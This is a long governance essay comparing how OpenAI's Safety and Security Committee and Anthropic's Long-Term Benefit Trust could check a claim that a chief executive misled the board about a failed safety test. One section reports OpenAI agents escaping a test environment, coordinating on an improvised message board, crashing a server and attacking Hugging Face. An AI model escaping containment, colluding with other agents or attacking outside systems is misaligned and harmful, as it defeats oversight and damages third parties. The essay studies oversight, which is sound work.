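The Committee doesn't seem to have its own staff. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien 2025), Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the Foundation had no staff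 dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a grantmaking organization and said that the Group "does AI research and ensures safety".

Calvin and his co-authors are adversaries of the company, and a lack of public evidence of staff doesn't prove that there are none. Still, members with other jobs would find it hard to run an investigation themselves, especially if the only people who could help them worked for the accused.

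### The Hugging Face incident as a test of briefings

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one accused Altman of hiding this from the Committee, but the incident shows that a briefing can contain very little even when no one lies.

According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were writing to each other on an improvised message board, but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack followed that weekend. OpenAI realized about a week later that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging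 Face had disclosed the attack.

It isn't public whether anyone told the Committee about the earlier failures. If managers didn't realize the failures mattered, an honest briefing could have left them out. But one employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so members who talked to engineers regularly might have heard about the problem sooner. OpenAI has since said the Committee will oversee its investigation.

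### What Anthropic's trustees can ask for

The Trust appears to have a broader right to information than the Committee. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust, describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any kind of information or resources, as long as the request reasonably serves the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the Trust.

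Neither example would justify withholding the engineer's file, because a safety review should contain little or no customer information and costs almost nothing to copy. "Resources" might even cover an outside investigator. However, the lawyers were giving examples, so the agreement may contain other grounds for refusing, such as legal privilege or security. Whoever at Anthropic answers the request also probably works for the chief executive.

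The lawyers' description may also be out of date. They wrote it when the Trust was new and could elect only one of five directors, and they explained that Anthropic could change the key agreements later, in some cases by a supermajority vote of shareholders without the trustees' consent. loops thought the stock market listing might make the unpublished trust agreement public. The lawyers' account is good evidence that Anthropic once granted the right to request information, but that right can't be verified today without the agreement's current wording.

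The trustees' right to advance notice has a firmer basis, because it is in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can read. loops' examples of the actions it covers are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect, which would be valuable if Anthropic were about to sell its best model. It does little for an engineer who says that a model failed its review. An ordinary product release isn't among loops' examples, and even if the right covered one, the company would only have to tell the trustees about the release. They would still have to take the company's word for the test result.

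Consultation is an even weaker source of information. Anthropic describes the trustees as advising the board and the company's leaders on how to spread the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. The trustees need some information to give that advice, but Anthropic's leaders can decide what to ask them about. The lawyers also said that the trustees must consult the company on certain matters.

The Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trustees a more regular source of information. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic had to consult the Trust before the board changed the policy. Before going ahead with a model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the capability report behind it and any feedback from reviewers.

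This could expose a false slide. If the trustees had a report showing a failed test, and a director told them the board had heard the model passed, they would know something was wrong. But the accused would be one of the two people responsible for sending the report, and could send the wrong version or leave out critical feedback. These terms also predate the February 2026 rewrite, so they are only a guide to what the trustees receive now.

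The trustees' best source may be the directors they elect. Unlike the trustees, these directors have a legal right to inspect Anthropic's records. They include Hastings, whom The Standard names as the lead independent director, and both members of the safety and risk committee. A trustee who received the engineer's letter could ask any of them to get the file. The directors might not be free to show it to the trustees, because they must protect the company's confidential information. It is unverified whether Anthropic has an agreement that lets them share it. But if they found a lie, they could take it to the rest of the board without showing the trustees the file.

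The Trust could also use its right as a shareholder to ask for the board's minutes and papers. It might get the slide and a record of the meeting, but probably not the raw test results.

The two bodies also differ in how well they could assess a technical file. Anthropic describes its trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four serving in October 2026 is known mainly for work on AI. They would probably want help judging whether a second round of tests had fixed the problem. Kolter and Christiano could assess the results themselves.

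### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could give either body information that hasn't gone through the chief executive. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether humans could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety group, have done something similar. OpenAI let both examine its internal records about the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They published their own account in August.

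In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first four organizations. Depending on the evaluation, they can use model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers who did the work.

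An evaluator with that access could find the engineer's test result without asking the chief executive, but its terms make this an unreliable way to check on him. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team might come across a failed review, but it isn't there to check what anyone told the board.

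Apollo's right to publish also has limits, according to its announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

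That is a reasonable compromise for a finding about a model, and readers would at least know that something was missing. A finding about the chief executive would be much harder to publish. If an engineer told Apollo that the chief executive had lied about a test, his company would decide whether to confirm it. Apollo could still publish if it found the records, but records of what he told the board are probably outside its assignment.

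thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi thought that this was plausibly true. If Anthropic's evaluators do get the access that it pledged, they would be better placed to find the engineer's file. They would still need a way to take it to a director or a trustee.

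Evaluators depend on insiders to tell them where to look, and the October dismissals may have made insiders more cautious about doing so, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers dismissed, wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had to do with raising concerns, and said in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that many of its researchers work productively with such organizations. Korbak and colleagues note that one of the three had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

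### Employees who write directly

An employee can also write directly to a member. Her letter won't settle whether the chief executive lied, but it can identify the model to ask about, the date, and who ran the test. The member can then request a specific dated file. That is much harder for the company to deflect than a request for "everything about model safety", because the company can't easily claim not to understand it.

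Some misconduct would probably come to light only if someone reported it. If a chief executive secretly used an unreleased model, he wouldn't mention it in a briefing, and a member with the right to demand documents would have no reason to ask for the access logs unless someone who had seen them tipped the member off.

An employee who writes while she still works at the company can check whether a file has moved and answer questions about it. If she writes after being dismissed, she no longer has access to the company's systems and can only describe what she remembers.

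### The case for relying on briefings

Boards mostly rely on briefings, for good reasons. The Committee's members have other jobs, and so do most of Anthropic's trustees. A frontier company produces far more test data than they could read, and a raw result can mislead someone who doesn't know how the test works. The people who ran the test can usually explain it best.

Delaware law supports this division of labor by protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A board that had to check every statement would get little done. An officer who lies to the board breaks a legal duty and risks dismissal, which deters most officers from lying. Security is also a reason to keep some files from part-time members, such as detailed instructions for an attack that a model can assist. The California agreement also allows OpenAI to arrange the Foundation's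 access to its research in a way that protects the value of its intellectual property.

Anthropic's lawyers described the Trust's design as a balance between the trustees' independence and a "close working relationship" with the company. Executives may speak more openly to trustees who ask questions than to trustees who bring investigators.

These are strong arguments for ordinary business, where Kolter's testimony suggests that the Committee gets the information it needs. They fail when the officer giving the briefing is the one accused. A director who has received a credible accusation against an officer can no longer rely on that officer in good faith, so even the legal protection gives her a reason to check what the officer says.

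Checking needn't take much work. A company could have its review team send each test result to the Committee or the Trust on the same day it goes to the chief executive. Members wouldn't have to read every result, as long as they had them when somebody complained.

### Could either body get the safety review file?

At OpenAI, Kolter would start with an advantage because he should already have the slide. He could compare it with the engineer's write-up and see within minutes that the two conflict. He could then ask the review team for the later test records and, judging by his experience before releases, would probably get them. If the innocent explanation is right and another team had fixed the model, the matter might end there.

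If managers refused or stalled, the Committee would need help from other directors. Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group board and could use a Group director's right to inspect the file. The Foundation board could also insist on access under its agreement with the Group, if the agreement covers this kind of request.

The chief executive's messages would be harder to get. Messages on company systems are company records, but the staff who would have to preserve them work for him. The Committee might not have the power to hire an outside firm, and nobody at the company would normally hand over messages from his personal phone without a court order or his consent.

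At Anthropic, the trustees wouldn't have seen the slide unless a director or the company sent it to them. Under the agreement the lawyers described, they could ask for both the slide and the review file, and none of the known grounds for refusal would apply. If Anthropic refused anyway, the trustees could ask a director such as Hastings or Narasimhan to inspect the records. He would have a clear legal right to see the file, and he could probably compare it with his memory of the slide.

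The file can therefore probably be obtained at both companies, as long as at least one director other than the chief executive is willing to press for it. The right to have someone who doesn't work for the chief executive copy his messages is unverified at both.

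## How independent each body is of the person accused

A member who has both the slide and the test file still has to decide what to do about the chief executive. She may have known him for years, or he may have helped her get her seat. Either tie could lead even a careful person to accept the innocent explanation too soon.

### Five tests of independence

The engineer needs a body that the chief executive can't sway, which means checking five things:

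1. He is not a member.
2. He does not choose the members or remove them.
3. He does not control their pay or any stake they have in the company.
4. He has no close personal or business tie to them.
5. He cannot disband the body.

Whether the accused person is a member of the body is easiest to check, but it shows little about the body's independence. A chief executive who isn't a member can still appoint friends if he picks the members, and if he can disband the body, he has power over it whoever its members are.

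Companies that call a director "independent" usually mean it in a stock exchange's looser sense. Nasdaq treats directors as independent if they aren't executives or employees and have no relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with their judgment. Some relationships rule a director out automatically, such as having worked for the company in the past three years, being a close relative of one of its executive officers, or having received more than $120,000 from it in a year on top of board fees.

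Nasdaq's definition covers a director's independence from the company, but an engineer reporting a leader cares about the director's independence from that leader. An old friend of the chief executive can qualify if the board, on which the chief executive usually sits, thinks the friendship doesn't matter. A director who owns many shares, and would lose money in a scandal, can also qualify. Qualifying doesn't depend on who proposed the director for the job.

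Delaware's courts look closely at personal ties when judging a director's independence. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from contaminated ice cream that killed three people, the state's Supreme Court found reason to doubt that one director of the manufacturer, Blue Bell, could judge its chief executive impartially. The director, a retired finance chief, owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him.

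### The Committee with Altman on it

OpenAI (2024) announced the Committee on 28 May 2024 with nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other five were senior staff. Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist, Matt Knight ran security, and John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Aleksander Madry led the alignment, safety systems and preparedness teams.

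Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine places. Paul Nakasone's arrival in June made it six of ten.

Directors with a conflict of interest normally step aside, and Altman could have done so in a case about himself. Five of his employees and four outside directors would then have judged him. OpenAI didn't explain whether the employees had votes, but even without votes they would have been present.

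Altman's company also controlled the jobs of the Committee members it employed. In July 2024, during the Committee's first review, OpenAI moved one of them, Madry, from preparedness to a research project on AI reasoning. There is no sign that this was a punishment, but a member whose employer can reassign him in the middle of a review isn't independent of the person who runs the company.

The membership made more sense for the Committee's assigned task, which was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days and recommend improvements to the full board. The people who ran those safeguards were the obvious ones to ask. The membership made much less sense a week later, when OpenAI pointed to the Committee in response to employees who wanted a way to take concerns to the board.

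OpenAI created the Committee after a month that damaged its reputation on safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then argued in *The Economist* that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves when profits are at stake. These criticisms came before the Committee existed, so they weren't about Altman's seat on it, but they explain why a safety committee made up entirely of directors and staff did little to reassure people.

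### Kolter's appointment and Altman's departure

The review ended with recommendations in five areas, the first being "independent governance for safety & security". On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that it was adopting them. The Committee would become an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Taylor, Altman and the five staff members were no longer listed as members.

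OpenAI didn't mention Altman's departure from the committee or give a reason for it. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, thought the company seemed to be responding to concerns about conflicts of interest. That is the natural reading, given the recommendation. It also means a committee that included Altman proposed a version without him and a board that included him agreed, so he either supported the change or didn't stop it.

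The change fixed the worst problem, because an employee could now write to the Committee without writing to Altman. It also meant that he and his subordinates no longer served on it together. Kolter had joined OpenAI's board only that August, so he had no part in forming the original Committee.

All four members of the Safety and Security Committee sat on OpenAI's board with Altman. OpenAI gave the Committee oversight of model launches "along with the full board", so Altman kept a vote on the board that shared the Committee's main power. Three of the four had also served with him on the original Committee.

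Some overlap is unavoidable, since a board committee consists of directors. The overlap also helps, because members who reach a conclusion about the chief executive can argue for it at the board meeting and vote on it. How much this helps the engineer depends on how many of the other directors would listen.

### OpenAI's Committee today

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made the Committee more independent of the business. Kolter and Christiano, the two confirmed members, are only observers on the Group board, so they don't share responsibility with Altman for the company's commercial results. But they still sit with him on the Foundation board.

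Altman also has a say in who joins the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation's directors elect new directors, and boards normally appoint their own committees. As a director, Altman would have one vote on both, unless the board asked him not to take part. One vote wouldn't give him control, but ideally an accused chief executive would have no say in these decisions.

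Neither confirmed member has a known close tie to Altman. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, partly under Altman, but left more than five years ago. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. A company's praise for its own appointee isn't strong evidence, but it is believable here because Christiano has held senior roles at a research nonprofit and in government, so he doesn't depend on OpenAI for his reputation.

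D'Angelo is a harder case, if he still serves. His company, Quora, sells access to chatbots, including OpenAI's, through a service called Poe. Quora's payments to OpenAI are probably tiny next to OpenAI's revenue, so they might not count under Nasdaq's rules, but D'Angelo has a business reason to stay on good terms with Altman. However, he was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. A tie like this is a reason to question a member's independence, and the member's record can help answer that question.

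Pay and financial stakes are the least clear part of the Committee's independence. OpenAI has not said in any of its announcements about the Committee what members are paid, who decides their pay, or whether any of them owns shares in the Group, so it is unverified whether the Committee passes this test.

Altman could not disband the Committee alone. The full Foundation board could ordinarily abolish one of its own committees, but OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity, that this one would keep its authority.

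That protection lasts only as long as OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general. Fried, a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2026), expected OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement to make little difference, because the attorneys general still required the Foundation to focus on safety and security. He worried more about what would happen if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, and said it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, and any request would probably attract a lot of attention, so this would be a slow way for a chief executive to get rid of an investigation.

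### How Anthropic's trustees get and lose their seats

Anthropic's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected new members themselves, but according to Morley and colleagues, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views.

Dario Amodei cannot veto a candidate for trustee, but he learns who the candidates are and can object before any of them has the power to judge him. Candidates may also meet him before joining. When Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine's appointment, Fontaine said that his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had made clear that the company took the challenges of AI seriously. Any sensible candidate would want such meetings, but they also make it less likely that someone who distrusts the chief executive will join the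 Trust.

Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers explained that short terms let trustees reassess one another often, so a trustee who had become too close to the company could be gone within a year. Short terms could also hurt a trustee who pursued a complaint against the chief executive, because she would soon need her colleagues to re-elect her. If a second term counts as an appointment, which is unverified, the trustees would also have to ask the chief executive for his views on her.

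Neither Anthropic, when it announced the Trust, nor its lawyers described a way to remove a trustee before the one-year term ends, though the trust agreement may well contain one. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 22 October 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the provisions that govern the Trust. Who can remove a trustee mid-term, and for what reasons, is unverified.

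The company can also take trustees to court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for misusing their powers, so Delaware lets the trust agreement give someone else the right to sue. Anthropic's agreement gives it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. If the trustees started asking about the false slide, the company could claim in court that they were exceeding their purpose. It would probably lose, because a lie about a safety test is close to the center of the Trust's purpose, but the trustees would still have to defend themselves against a company that the accused runs.

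The trustees would also need their own lawyers. David Berger and Amy Simmerman, two of the outside lawyers who designed the Trust, are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which is also among the law firms listed on Anthropic's registration statement. Enron's law firm had a similar conflict of interest when it looked into Watkins's warning. It is unverified whether the trustees have a law firm that doesn't work for Anthropic.

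### Who has served on the Trust

Nine people have served as trustees since 2023:

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | By spring 2024 | Possible conflict of interest |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 2024 | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026 | Concluded her term |
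| Zach Robinson | 2023 | January 2026 | Concluded his term |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Still serving | |

Going by these appointments, the Trust has not had all five members since Matheny left, and for about a year it had only three. Empty seats leave fewer people to share the work of an investigation and make each departure matter more, though they don't give the chief executive a vote.

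*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, had left the Trust because of a potential conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Leaving for that reason is a good sign for the Trust's standards. The post added that Matheny and Christiano were the Trust's two AI safety experts, and that nobody had replaced either by 31 May.

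Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, he planned to return to Stanford that summer to run two of its programs. By August he had taken an executive job at Anthropic instead. He presumably discussed the job while he was still a trustee, though there is no evidence that this affected anything he did. But if the engineer had written to the Trust that summer, one of the people reading her letter might have been negotiating for a job at the company run by the man she accused.

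### Trustees' money

Anthropic bars trustees from having a financial stake in the company. This is stricter than Nasdaq's rules for independent directors, who often receive much of their pay in shares. If the engineer's report were true and Anthropic's value fell, no trustee would lose money on Anthropic shares.

The ban doesn't cover everything a trustee could gain from the company. Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can get a senior job there, and no published rule makes trustees wait before taking one. A waiting period of a year or two would be an easy fix. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees also don't include their pay or who sets it, so the test on pay is unverified here too.

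Trustees also do some work alongside the company's staff. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and other areas of its work, and that trustees advise its leaders on critical decisions. This is very different from having the chief executive as a boss, but it could still lead a trustee to see herself as his adviser, and an adviser might prefer to raise an accusation with him privately before doing anything else.

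### Who could override the Trust

A supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required grows over time. Anthropic calls this power a "failsafe" and justified it by arguing that people rarely get an experimental structure right on the first try.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody can judge the failsafe without knowing its thresholds, and that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach them. The post later added a partial answer: the two companies held no voting shares and would not count toward the majority. Their lack of votes made a takeover by big investors less likely but gave more weight to shareholders with votes, including the founders.

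According to the registration statement, the seven co-founders' Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the public offering. A new class of shares lets other employees vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. He is a blogger who also writes as thezvi, and this is his own interpretation of a long legal document.

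Even if he is right, Dario Amodei couldn't do it by himself. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Assuming a majority decides, he would need three of the other six. One is his sister, and another is Jared Kaplan, who might have approved the release that the engineer complained about. He would then have to win over the employees, some of whom would be the engineer's colleagues. That is a real obstacle, especially if the accusation were public, but a smaller one than OpenAI's, because the founders and employees all work for Anthropic, while the attorneys general work for the public.

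### Anthropic's board committees

The board's safety and risk committee has some independence from Dario Amodei. The Trust elected both of its members, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, to the board, and neither is an employee. Narasimhan runs Novartis, which might buy a lot of AI services, so any contract between Novartis and Anthropic would matter for the test on business ties. Because the committee has only two members, it would also have trouble reaching a decision if one of them hesitated.

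The nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board, is less independent. According to Reuters' account of the filing, Daniela Amodei can sit on it because Anthropic uses the exemption for controlled companies. Nasdaq would otherwise require independent directors to choose or recommend the candidates, and she is both the company's president and the chief executive's sister, either of which disqualifies her as independent. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the votes, just enough for Anthropic to qualify for the exemption.

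Shareholders in a founder-controlled company can expect the founders to have a say over the board, and Nasdaq's exemption reflects that. The directors whom the Trust elects also owe their seats mainly to the trustees, although the nominating committee must consent to one of them. The effect on an accusation against Dario Amodei would therefore be indirect, in that some of the directors judging him would know that his sister had a say in whether they kept their seats.

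Daniela Amodei's other position, as chair of Anthropic's board, could affect the engineer sooner, because an employee who wanted to accuse a chief executive would often start with the chair. Even if she weren't related to Anthropic's chief executive, she would be a poor choice to receive the letter. She works under him and owns nearly as many shares, about 241 million Class A shares to his 245 million. The engineer should write instead to Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, a role that companies create for when the chair isn't independent.

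### The case for having insiders

Employees of a frontier company know things that outsiders don't. Schulman or Weng could have read the engineer's write-up in 2024 and seen fairly quickly whether the failed test measured anything important, which a former general counsel of Sony could not have done. Insiders also know which team would have retested the model and who would remember doing it. Even Altman's membership had a use, since a committee that wants to change how a company tests its models benefits from including the person who can order the change.

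Few people understand frontier models well without having worked for one of the companies that build them. A rule that excluded everyone with ties like Christiano's might leave nobody who could follow a technical dispute.

The Trust may already have given up some focus on AI safety to gain independence. Its members are distinguished and own no shares in Anthropic, but after reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

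The argument for including insiders is good for most of what the two bodies do. It is much weaker for an accusation against the chief executive, because the insiders who know most also have the most to lose by speaking against him. Insiders can share what they know as witnesses or advisers without being members, but only if someone can call on them, and the right of either body to hire its own experts or question staff privately is partly unverified. A body without those rights loses more by excluding insiders.

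Former insiders are probably the best compromise between expertise and independence. They understand the work, and a chief executive has little power over someone who left years ago and has built a career elsewhere. Christiano's appointment is a good example, and either body would benefit from more members like him.

### How the two bodies score

In the table below, "partly" means that the chief executive has some influence but can't decide the matter alone.

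| Test | Committee, May 2024 | Committee, late 2026 | Trust, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is not a member | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| He does not choose or remove members | Fails: five members were his staff | Partly: he has one vote on the Foundation board | Partly: trustees must consult him on appointments; removal rules are unverified |
| He does not control pay or stakes | Fails for the five staff | Unverified | Passes on stakes; pay is unverified |
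| He has no close ties to members | Fails for the five staff | Passes for Kolter and Christiano; unclear who else serves | Passes on what is public, but one trustee left for a job at the company |
| He cannot disband the body | Partly: the full board could, and he had one vote | Passes, while the agreement with the attorneys general lasts | Partly: founders and employees together may be able to override it |

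The Committee has improved a great deal since 2024 and is now better protected than the Trust against being abolished. The Trust has the clearer rule on money. Neither chief executive can choose the members of the body that would hear a complaint against him, but each has some influence over the choice, which would be easy to remove while a complaint is open. OpenAI's Foundation board could bar an accused director from voting on the Committee's membership, and Anthropic's trustees could suspend their duty to consult an accused chief executive, if the trust agreement allows it.

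Anthropic has already written a rule like this for another of the chief executive's powers. Before the public offering, its certificate of incorporation let him break a tied board vote unless, as loops pointed out, he had a conflict of interest in the result.

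## OpenAI: from delaying a model to dismissing an executive

Suppose the Committee now has the slide and the test file and has ruled out the innocent explanations. It has written powers to deal with the model, but no known power over the chief executive's job. To dismiss him, its members would have to win votes on OpenAI's two boards, which share almost all their members.

### What the Committee can stop

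Under OpenAI's September 2024 update, the Committee could delay a launch but shared that oversight with the full board, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the Committee could act alone. The Committee was also to approve the framework of safety criteria for launches, which gives it some influence before any particular model is ready.

The wording became stronger a year later, when OpenAI reorganized. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Committee can require steps that reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This version doesn't mention the full board. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the Group that would give the Committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. That is better than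 a right to object, because the Group should not go ahead until the Committee has agreed.

So the Committee can probably stop a release alone. Some doubt remains because the September 2024 resolution that defines its authority is unpublished. The approval right also has to be consistent with practice before the reorganization, and Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the Committee already had. If the full board previously had to confirm a halt, the chief executive would have a vote on it. Whether the board had to do so is unverified.

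Kolter has become more open about how often the Committee uses the power. In the same November 2025 interview, he said that it could "request delays" until certain mitigations were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Both times he described the Committee as asking for delays, although the agreements let it require them. If managers agree to every request, the Committee never has to order a delay, so its record doesn't show what would happen if a chief executive refused.

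In the invented case, the model is already in public use. The Committee could still require mitigation measures, such as blocking requests that get the model to help with the attack. Whether it could withdraw the model is less clear, since OpenAI's promise is about halting a release. The Committee could certainly review the next model more strictly.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the reorganization closed in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

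The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. This stock is unrelated to Anthropic's shares of the same name. As long as the Foundation holds it, the Foundation board alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove any of them at any time. Only the Foundation board can decide to give the stock up.

In mid-2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors. All but Kolter also sat on the Group board. They included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who co-founded the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners. Christiano's arrival in September brought the total to nine, assuming nobody has left since.

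| Director | Foundation board | Group board | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Left in 2024 |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | Left in 2024 |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer, no vote | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Observer, no vote | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Member in 2024, now unconfirmed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | Member in 2025, now unconfirmed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Member in 2024, now unconfirmed |
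| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Yes | No known role |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | No known role |

Seven people therefore sit on both boards, and they make up the whole Group board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The overlap also means that most of the Foundation board's members are supervising themselves when they supervise the Group board.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites the Group's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of seven, that is two directors. Based on the October 2025 ownership figures, reaching two thirds without the Foundation would take Microsoft and nearly all the other shareholders. Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way. They might remove one or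 two directors who had acted against a chief executive they liked, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The campaigners worried more about the overlap between the two boards. They argued that if the shared directors turned out to be loyal mainly to the Group, the Foundation's power to hire and fire Group directors would be "effectively meaningless". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since weakened that claim, because two formal requests for a delay are some evidence. But requesting a delay is a much smaller step than replacing a director, and the Foundation is not known to have replaced a Group director.

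### What the attorneys general secured

Besides keeping the Committee in the Foundation and giving its chair access to the Group's meetings, OpenAI promised the attorneys general several things that would affect a case against a chief executive:

- On safety and security issues, Group directors must consider only the company's mission and may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders. This covers everything that the Committee's members do or decide in that role.
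- Most Group directors must be independent of management, and only independent directors may sit on the Group's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Altman can't join any of the three.
- At least two Foundation directors, including the Committee's chair, must stay off the Group board. OpenAI had a year to find the second, and Christiano's appointment met the deadline with about a month to spare.
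- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit purpose, sell itself, or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.

OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the Committee's authority. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to losing its sole right to appoint Group directors or to a change in who controls the Group. The state can't veto a change just because it receives notice, but three weeks is enough time to go to court. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

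Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general can enforce the terms. The engineer isn't a party to either agreement, so she can't enforce them herself, but she can send the attorneys general her evidence.

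Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission. That possibility gives the Foundation's directors a reason to take a documented lie seriously. Intervention is a poor way to dismiss a chief executive, though, because an attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors had broken their duties. The directors would have a good defense if they had looked into the matter and honestly believed the chief executive.

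### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Delaware law lets a company's bylaws change the usual rule for dismissing officers, as JD Supra explained after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The Group's bylaws do change it. Altman is the Group's chief executive, so its board decides whether to dismiss him.

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, summarized court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Until October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. Since then, dismissal has required the votes of two thirds of the Group's non-employee directors. The Group has six such directors, so dismissing Altman takes four votes, and three directors can block it.

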